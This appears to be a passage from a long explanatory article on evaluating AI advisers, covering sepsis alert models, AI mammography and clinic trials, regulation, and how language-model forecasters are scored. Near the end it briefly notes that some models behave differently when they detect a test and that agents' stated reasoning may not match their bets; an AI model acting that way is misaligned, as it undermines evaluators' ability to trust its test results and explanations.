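Suppose the hospital randomly assigns 2,000 similar patients to two equal groups and shows doctors the alarms for only one group. With the figures above, 50 patients deteriorate in the group with hidden alarms and 20 in the other. The difference of 30 is the benefit of showing the alarms, including everything doctors did in response, and is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The hospital can also check the accuracy of the predictions in the group with hidden alarms, because doctors there could not act on them.

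Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, examine what to do with the other group when measuring accuracy. Evaluators normally leave it out, which wastes half the data. They use a common score called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher risk score than one who didn't, with ties counting as half. For the hospital's alarm it works out like this:

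| Group | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Alarms hidden | 0.87 |
| Alarms shown | 0.70 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.79 |

Averaging makes the alarm look worse than it is, and when two models perform similarly, it can lead the hospital to choose the one that is worse at finding patients it can help. Chen and colleagues show that averaging lowers the measured performance of models that give high scores to the patients who benefit most from treatment. Treatment prevents the outcome in those patients, so their high scores look like mistakes.

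Their method reweights the treated patients to resemble the people who would have had the outcome without treatment. It does this in two ways and averages the results. One way estimates each patient's untreated risk from the untreated group, and the other corrects the treated outcomes for the estimated effect of treatment. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method chose the better model more consistently than leaving out the treated group did. It depends on those estimates being sound, which is hardest to ensure in the small trials that most need the extra data.

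Randomised trials must be large when outcomes are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an adviser halves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial needs roughly 47,000 people in each group. Doctors who see alarms for some patients may also start to notice the same signs in patients in the control group, which shrinks the measured difference. Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, but the trial then needs more patients because those in the same ward have a lot in common. A public hurricane forecast can't be randomised because everyone sees the same one.

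Staggered introduction is a compromise for organisations that intend to give everyone the advice eventually. Hospitals start using the adviser at different times, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If deteriorations fall from 50 to 30 per 1,000 patients in a hospital that has started and from 50 to 45 in one that hasn't, the estimated benefit is 15 fewer per 1,000, because the rate would probably have fallen by 5 without the adviser. The estimate assumes that both hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the model is updated partway through, the result will also combine the effects of two versions.

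### Using the records that already exist

Once an adviser is in routine use, switching it off for a test can be difficult. Chen and colleagues note that a dedicated team often delivers the treatment, such as follow-up calls to patients who have left hospital, and that a pause could mean sending the team home. Many evaluators have only the records of what happened. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, writes that the basic problem with these records is that they come from the decision system the new one is supposed to improve. He credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with making several common workarounds more rigorous and applying their methods to a real criminal justice case.

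One approach is to weight the untreated patients so that they represent all patients. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones, leaving 20 severe and 80 mild cases untreated. Counting each untreated severe case five times and each untreated mild case 1.25 times restores the original balance of 100 to 100. This works if the records contain everything that influenced the doctors. It fails if a rule sends every severe case for treatment, because no untreated severe cases remain to count. Such rules are common, and Chen and colleagues cite hospitals that offer help to every patient above a fixed score on a readmission index.

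A fixed threshold allows another comparison, called regression discontinuity. If doctors get an alert at a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly alike, except that doctors are alerted only about those at 21%. If 18% of patients just below the threshold deteriorate and only 9% of those just above it do, the alert probably cut the rate of deterioration among patients just above it by about half. This result provides little evidence about patients with a predicted risk of 60%, who may gain much more from treatment or may be beyond help.

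Regression discontinuity normally assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. A model that keeps learning violates this assumption, because each treated patient's outcome feeds into the next update and can move later patients across the treatment threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) introduces a version of the method for such models and tests it in simulations based on a cardiovascular risk model. To use it, a hospital would need to have kept the risk score each patient received at the time, because recalculating old scores with the current model would put some patients on the wrong side of the threshold.

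## Checking AI advisers in medicine

A clinical AI adviser should go through much the same checks as a new weather model. Its developer tests it on old patient records, other hospitals test it on their own patients, and it then runs during ordinary care without showing doctors its output. Medicine also needs a trial of whether patients do better with the system before it enters routine use, and then monitoring for as long as doctors rely on it. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly install sepsis warning tools without validating them first.

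### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that causes about a third of hospital deaths in the US. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk several times an hour and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

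Epic's tests on past records gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. This means that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without it about four times in five. The equivalent test in weather forecasting uses withheld years of weather data. Unlike weather records, which are mostly measurements that don't depend on what forecasters believe, hospital records largely reflect what doctors suspected and did. A model that learns from them can pick up the doctors' suspicions.

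In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The AUROC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's hit rate was 33%, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had also spotted most of the 843 patients it correctly flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient the doctors might have missed. The model added little to ordinary care, which is the baseline here, as CLIPER5 is for hurricane tracks.

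Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each team identified sepsis. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria from US health agencies. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition of sepsis was imprecise. Weather agencies also get different scores from different reference datasets, but they can check those datasets against thermometers, whereas no single measurement establishes that a patient has sepsis.

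A later study of 77,000 patients looked at when the model made its predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the AUROC as a percentage:

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The Epic sepsis model looked accurate mainly because its risk score rose after doctors had begun to test and treat for sepsis. Counting those late scores is like judging a hurricane model on forecasts it made after landfall. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Houston emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

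### Version 2 at other hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single regression formula, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in four US health systems, on 227,091 visits, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. They set the alert threshold separately in each system so that the model caught 60% of the cases they counted:

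| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version ran in the background on the same patients, so the two could be compared directly. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 had a higher one everywhere. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

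A model's good results at one hospital are weak evidence that it will work at another, because hospitals treat different patients, order different tests and keep records differently. This differs from testing a weather model in another ocean, where hurricanes follow the same physics. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Each hospital therefore has to check the model itself.

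Leaving cases out of a test can also make a model look better than it is. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the test excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, that left 70% of sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. NHC's rule that a missing forecast doesn't count can have the same effect.

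The results also depend on whether evaluators count patients or predictions. A patient may get dozens of scores during a stay, and counting by patient treats a single high score before sepsis as a success, even if it came days earlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, in another hospital's data, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 by patient but only 0.62 by prediction. When counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours, but this doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

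Version 2 was already sending alerts to staff during the four-system study. Under the study's definition, a patient has sepsis only if a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when version 2 arrived, which suggests that any effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

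### A silent run in Boston

Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals around Boston, ran version 2 silently before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored it on 198,494 visits in 2024 against three common definitions of sepsis:

| Definition, and its usual purpose | Cases | AUROC |
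|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1, hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The same predictions for the same patients look excellent or only good depending on how a case is defined. The widest definition also yields more than twice as many cases as the narrowest, so a hospital that changed definitions could appear to have had a surge in cases.

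Easy cases raised these figures. Patients went home from the emergency department after 68% of visits, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department were counted. Doctors need help with these sicker patients, since they can tell a sprained ankle from a serious infection without AI.

A sepsis alert helps only if staff respond to it, and a silent run can't test whether they will, because staff don't see the alerts. By contrast, people can use a more accurate hurricane track directly.

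### Trials of sepsis alerts

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care, only three of which measured what happened to treatment or patients. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the other group.

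Other trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 patients in which a sepsis flag, also sent to pharmacists, cut the time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that when hospital sites switched on a septic-shock alert in random order, the rate of early treatment was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without.

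The evidence that sepsis alerts save lives is weaker than the evidence that they speed up treatment. A widely cited study of the TREWS alert system found 18.7% fewer deaths among patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the study did not randomise how quickly doctors responded. Doctors respond faster on well-staffed shifts and to patients whose infection is obvious, and these patients might have done better anyway.

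### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI, a trial of AI support for reading mammograms, may be the strongest trial of an AI adviser in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

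Radiologists can follow up a suspicious mammogram within weeks, but a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Counting them took two years of follow-up for every woman:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
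| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), ecancer's version of the results announcement, says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because its margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly passed that test. This result is valuable because AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

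The gain in cancers found at screening is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain some of the other 65. Some may be cancers that standard screening would have found a round later, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. All of them raise the share of cancers found at screening, including those that women would have been better off not knowing about. If the AI mostly found cancers earlier, the next round of screening should find fewer in the AI group. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says further studies will follow these women through later rounds.

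The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara, but a newer version was available by the time the trial reported its results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A comparison like this is as easy and as useful as one on past hurricanes, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

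### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and warn of likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a first study of 39,849 visits, in which physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool. OpenAI was a partner in the study, so the results needed independent confirmation.

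A randomised trial followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool for about three months in 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients to keep the tool's influence out of the comparison group. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days:

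| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

The trial found no clear effect of AI on patients. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's.

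A modest benefit remains possible. The researchers' central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had, even before allowing for similarities between patients seen by the same officer. For deaths and hospital admissions, the researchers estimated that more than 100,000 patients would be needed. Almost every hurricane forecast is informative because it has a measurable error, whereas 98 in 100 clinic patients recover without a treatment failure and provide little information about which group did better.

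The tool improved what the officers wrote. In a sample of 2,000 visits, independent experts judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group. But the experts worked from notes and may partly have been rewarding better notes, so this is weaker evidence than a difference in patients' health.

Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public that the tool had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. As with Hurricane Melissa, one success can't show how often the tool helps.

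### Why a better model may not help patients

A correct alert helps only if several other things go right. Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis:

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| The model flags 60% of them in time | 600 |
| Staff had not yet noticed 30% of those | 180 |
| Staff act on half of those alerts | 90 |
| Earlier treatment saves one in 20 | 4.5 |

A better model that flagged 80% would save 6 patients instead of 4.5. Keeping the old model but persuading staff to act on 90% of its alerts would save about 8. These figures are invented, but they show why a large gain in accuracy can produce a gain in survival too small to detect.

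Staff often don't follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts, and the experts rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought 72% of these decisions were unjustified. Doctors may also gain little from a good adviser even in a test with no time pressure from patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a randomised trial of 50 US physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

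The opposite failure is to follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20 to 46% when it was wrong. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right 80% of the time, rising to 95% with good advice and falling to 30% with bad advice. The AI then has to be right in at least 77% of cases just to break even:

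0.77 × 95% + 0.23 × 30% ≈ 80%

Average accuracy hides this danger when the AI's mistakes cluster in one kind of patient. Explanations can add to the danger by increasing trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Even a well-used alert doesn't help a patient if no treatment works or if the patient would have recovered anyway. The alerts with the clearest effects tend to be tied to a specific action, such as the pharmacist's notification in the sepsis project. At another hospital, a high deterioration score triggered a meeting between nurse and physician. A regression discontinuity study found that patients scoring just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need escalated care than those just below it. The study measured the combined effect of the score and the meeting, so it doesn't show what the score would achieve alone.

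### What regulators require after approval

A weather agency can switch to a new model whenever it is satisfied with the tests, but a company that sells AI as a medical device may need a regulator's permission first. This requirement protects patients from untested changes but can also leave them with an outdated model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to ease this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA authorises them in advance (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan must set out the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their risks. For example, a company could commit to retraining its model every year and releasing the new version only if it beats the old one on a fixed set of scans. The FDA issued the current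 version of its guidance on these plans in August 2025. Some changes still need a new application, and the guidance also covers what information the label must include for users (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

This resembles freezing a training procedure instead of a network, as Google DeepMind did for its hurricane tests. The weakness is that the manufacturer usually tests each new version on stored records. A version that scores better on those records may still interrupt doctors more often or persuade them of the wrong things, and only live use will reveal that.

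US manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. The European Union's medical device regulation, which has applied since 2021, goes further. It requires manufacturers to collect data on their products throughout their use and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. For most software that guides diagnosis or treatment, they must also write a safety report every one or two years, depending on the risk class. The EU's AI Act will add a duty to monitor the performance of high-risk AI systems, but this has been postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

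Incident reports are better at catching device failures, such as a pacemaker that stops working, than diagnoses missed by an AI adviser. If a sepsis model gives no alert and the patient dies, staff may never learn that it should have given one, so they would not know to report it. US law also exempts some hospital software whose reasoning clinicians can review for themselves from incident-reporting rules.

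### No annual report for clinical AI

For clinical AI, no regulator publishes anything like NHC's annual verification report. The FDA lists the AI devices it has authorised and publishes reports of harm, but without the number of patients each device advised, nobody can calculate an error rate from those reports. Europe's periodic safety reports are mostly shared only between manufacturers and regulators.

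Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's own accuracy figures on version 2 of its model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A public table of both versions' results would have given those still using version 1 a reason to switch, or at least to consider it.

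Patient privacy doesn't rule out such a table. In the four-system study, each site analysed its own records using the same definition and threshold rule, and shared only the results. An annual version could add doctors' own performance at spotting sepsis as the baseline. Breast screening is closer to having the data it needs, because evaluators can match each reading to the interval cancers that follow. Lång wants continuous monitoring of AI in breast screening as its use spreads, since its effects may differ between regions and change over time.

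## Scoring language models as forecasters and advisers

A hurricane model predicts the same few quantities every six hours, so researchers can build a record of its errors with little extra work. People ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, about anything from the next election to how a county should prepare for a flood. Researchers can score an election prediction much as the National Hurricane Center scores a forecast, but advice about the flood is harder to score because it may not contain a prediction.

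### Questions about the future

A forecast can be scored only if the question has a deadline and a source that will settle it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026), an example of a weak question is whether 2027 will be "especially hot". A better one is whether NASA's temperature data will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record.

The forecaster states a probability and the organiser records the time. When the question resolves, the organiser scores the forecast, often with the Brier score. The recorded time matters because forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches, just as a 12-hour track forecast is easier than a five-day one.

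ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two sources of questions. A computer generates "dataset" questions from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts, and "market" questions come from websites where people bet on events or post probabilities. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at this kind of prediction. A new system waits 50 days for enough answers before it joins the main leaderboard. The scores appear on a scale that Epoch AI describes as running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess:

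Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs seasonal tournaments for bots, programs that combine language models with news searches and a set of instructions. Ten experienced human forecasters, the Pros, answer some of the same questions. According to Metaculus, the bots can't copy the Pros' forecasts because they can't see them. Metaculus chooses the ten bots it compares with the Pros by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection.

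### The standing in late 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for AI. In the institute's earlier analysis, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, well behind the superforecasters' 0.081.

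The human scores date from 2024 and rest on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset questions. The newest models answered none of these questions, as the institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so it adjusts the scores for question difficulty. Roughly, if superforecasters beat an older model by 0.02 in 2024 and a new model beats the same older model by 0.02 in 2026, the adjustment treats the superforecasters and the new model as equals. That works only if the older model was as good in 2026 as in 2024. If its knowledge had become outdated, the new model would look better than it is. NHC avoids this problem by scoring every model on the same storms.

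Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has an obvious interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. It also notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A system that copies the market will score as well as the market, but it gives no new information to a user who can look up the price. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

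Metaculus has more recent human forecasts, made on the same questions as the bots'. For a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5. The latest average comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December:

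| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The spring result comes from 99 shared questions. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The summer score is closer to zero but less certain, so it doesn't show that the gap narrowed further. A larger team of bots doesn't necessarily forecast better. All 274 summer entrants together scored −12.08, because including weak forecasters made the averaged forecasts worse.

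An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. But the Cup tests forecasts only four months ahead, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the best human forecasters.

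The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence than the Cup because they compare chosen teams rather than whoever finished on top. They suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Why tests on past questions mislead

Waiting to learn how events turn out is slow, so developers often test a language model on questions that have already resolved, asking it to forecast as if from an earlier date. Weather agencies test their models on old storms in the same way. Developers of a weather model can withhold whole years of data from training, but a language model learns from a huge body of text, much of which discusses the outcomes of earlier events.

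*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines this problem in models that read statements from the US central bank. A model asked what a 2021 statement implied about inflation may answer from training data showing that inflation rose, rather than from the statement. One check gives the model only a date and asks about an outcome reported only in later text, so a right answer can't have come from reading the statement. Another check compares versions of one model whose training data end at different dates.

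Developers usually rely on a model's stated training cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee the model has no later information. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 reported no known meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit on what its training data could include.

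Even a model with no memory of an outcome can sometimes deduce it from the fact that it is being tested on the question. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question written in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set concerned events that had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for a similar reason.

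Writing the questions after the events, from news reports, causes a different bias because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such set included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers could get more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting such patterns.

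Search results can also reveal later events, even when the search is limited to earlier dates. One search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page about the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo that was dated January but mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, announced in October. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although the date had no special link with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Removing pages with wrong dates wouldn't fix the second case, because today's search engine ranks old pages using information from later years. A safer test uses a stored collection of pages from the time and a simple search method built without later data.

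Questions from the same period also share causes. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of a hundred policy questions has an 80% chance of a "yes" if party A wins and 20% if party B wins:

| Strategy | Brier score if A wins | Brier score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bets on A and says 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Bets on B and says 20% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

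When many questions depend on the same election, an honest forecaster has the best average score across the possible results but never comes first, because whoever wins, a gambler who overstated that candidate's chances scores higher. A hundred such questions provide little more evidence of skill than one, and the same is true of successive forecasts of a single hurricane. Testing forecasters over several separate periods exposes the gamblers, as would several seasons of a live contest such as the Metaculus Cup.

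These faults mean that a good score on past questions could reflect either foresight or leakage, but they don't prove that the models forecast badly. AI forecasting companies still rerun their systems on snapshots of old data to improve them. This is useful for finding faults, as long as the final score comes from live questions.

### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

Some errors show up before any outcome is known. If a model gives a river a 30% chance of flooding and a 40% chance of flooding and closing the main road, at least one number is wrong, since the second event can't happen without the first. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten rules of this sort. These are four of them:

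| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Opposites | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same question get the same chance |
| Consequence | If A always leads to B, B is at least as likely as A |
| Condition | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both |

The researchers measured each violation by the profit it would give a gambler. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win, and accepts bets at those odds. A gambler can sell it two bets for 60 cents each, one on each party, with each bet paying $1 if its party wins. The gambler collects $1.20, pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins.

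The study uses a market whose prices move as people trade. If p is the stated chance of an event and q the stated chance of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is:

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For p = 50% and q = 60%, this gives 0.010, which the researchers took as the threshold for failing a check. For p = 89% and q = 1%, it gives 0.057. Each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%, but the second error is more serious because 1% is such a confident forecast.

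Models that broke fewer rules also tended to forecast better. On some checks, including the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9, while on others it was weak. The models were from 2024, and the correlation may be weaker among today's models, which forecast better and make fewer simple mistakes.

Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. A model that assigns 50% to every event and its opposite passes the first check. When the researchers built a system that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular rules, it improved on those rules but not on the others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. The checks are most useful for questions that will take years to resolve, because a model can fail them before the outcome is known. The study includes 3,000 checks on events due by 2028.

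### How a general adviser differs from a weather model

Every user of GDMI gets the same forecast, but a language model's answer depends on how the question is worded. If one official asks how likely a levee is to hold and another asks how likely it is to fail, the model's two answers may not add up to 100%. For a fair test, evaluators therefore have to ask each question in several ways and record how much the answers vary.

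Scores also depend on the system around the model. In Metaculus's spring comparison of its own bots, all with the same basic prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 8.62 points at a high reasoning setting and 6.47 at the ordinary one, although the margins of error overlapped. In the main tournament, outside developers' bots took all of the top ten places, ahead of every Metaculus bot. The winner ran several kinds of research in parallel before forecasting. A score for GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence of how well an office's own tool will perform, unless that tool uses the same settings, searches and instructions.

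Users also choose what to ask. In a ForecastBench sample that Paleka, Goel and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflict. A model could do very well on that mixture but poorly on the questions a county emergency office receives. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, makes the related point that keeping future information out of a test doesn't make the test realistic.

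Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they act. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Even a correct answer can mislead an official who needs to know what an evacuation order itself would change. Counties that order evacuations may have more storm deaths than counties that don't, because they order them when a storm is dangerous. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem with a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe both results.

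A company can withdraw a language model, or change it without telling users. The consistency researchers couldn't test an earlier forecasting system because it relied on online interfaces that the providers had since retired. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

Finally, language models can explain their forecasts. The Hindustan Times article says this helps persuade decision-makers to take forecasts seriously, and a good explanation lets an official check the facts behind a number. But a bad forecast can come with a fluent explanation, and the explanation may not be the real basis for what the system does. Stair AI (2026), which sells AI auditing tools, had 56 AI agents bet on World Cup matches, and 24% of the bets went against the outcome that the agent's own reasoning most supported.

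### A record for an emergency office

An emergency office that wants to know whether its AI adviser helps could keep a record much like NHC's. It would need an entry for each question, written before the outcome is known. Here is an invented one:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the river gauge at the bridge pass 5 metres by 18:00 on Friday? |
| Logged advice | Full question and answer, Wednesday 09:00, with the model version, settings and sources |
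| Stated probability | 35%, ranging from 30 to 45% over five wordings |
| Baseline | 20%, from the river agency's usual forecast |
| Officer's own probability | 15% before reading the advice, 30% afterwards |
| Resolution rule | The agency's published reading, with no score if the gauge fails |
| Decision | Close the riverside road from Thursday noon |
| Outcome, added later | 5.2 metres, so yes |

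On this question the adviser's Brier score is 0.42 and the baseline's is 0.64. After reading the advice, the officer moves three-quarters of the way towards the adviser's forecast, which improves the officer's score from 0.72 to 0.49.

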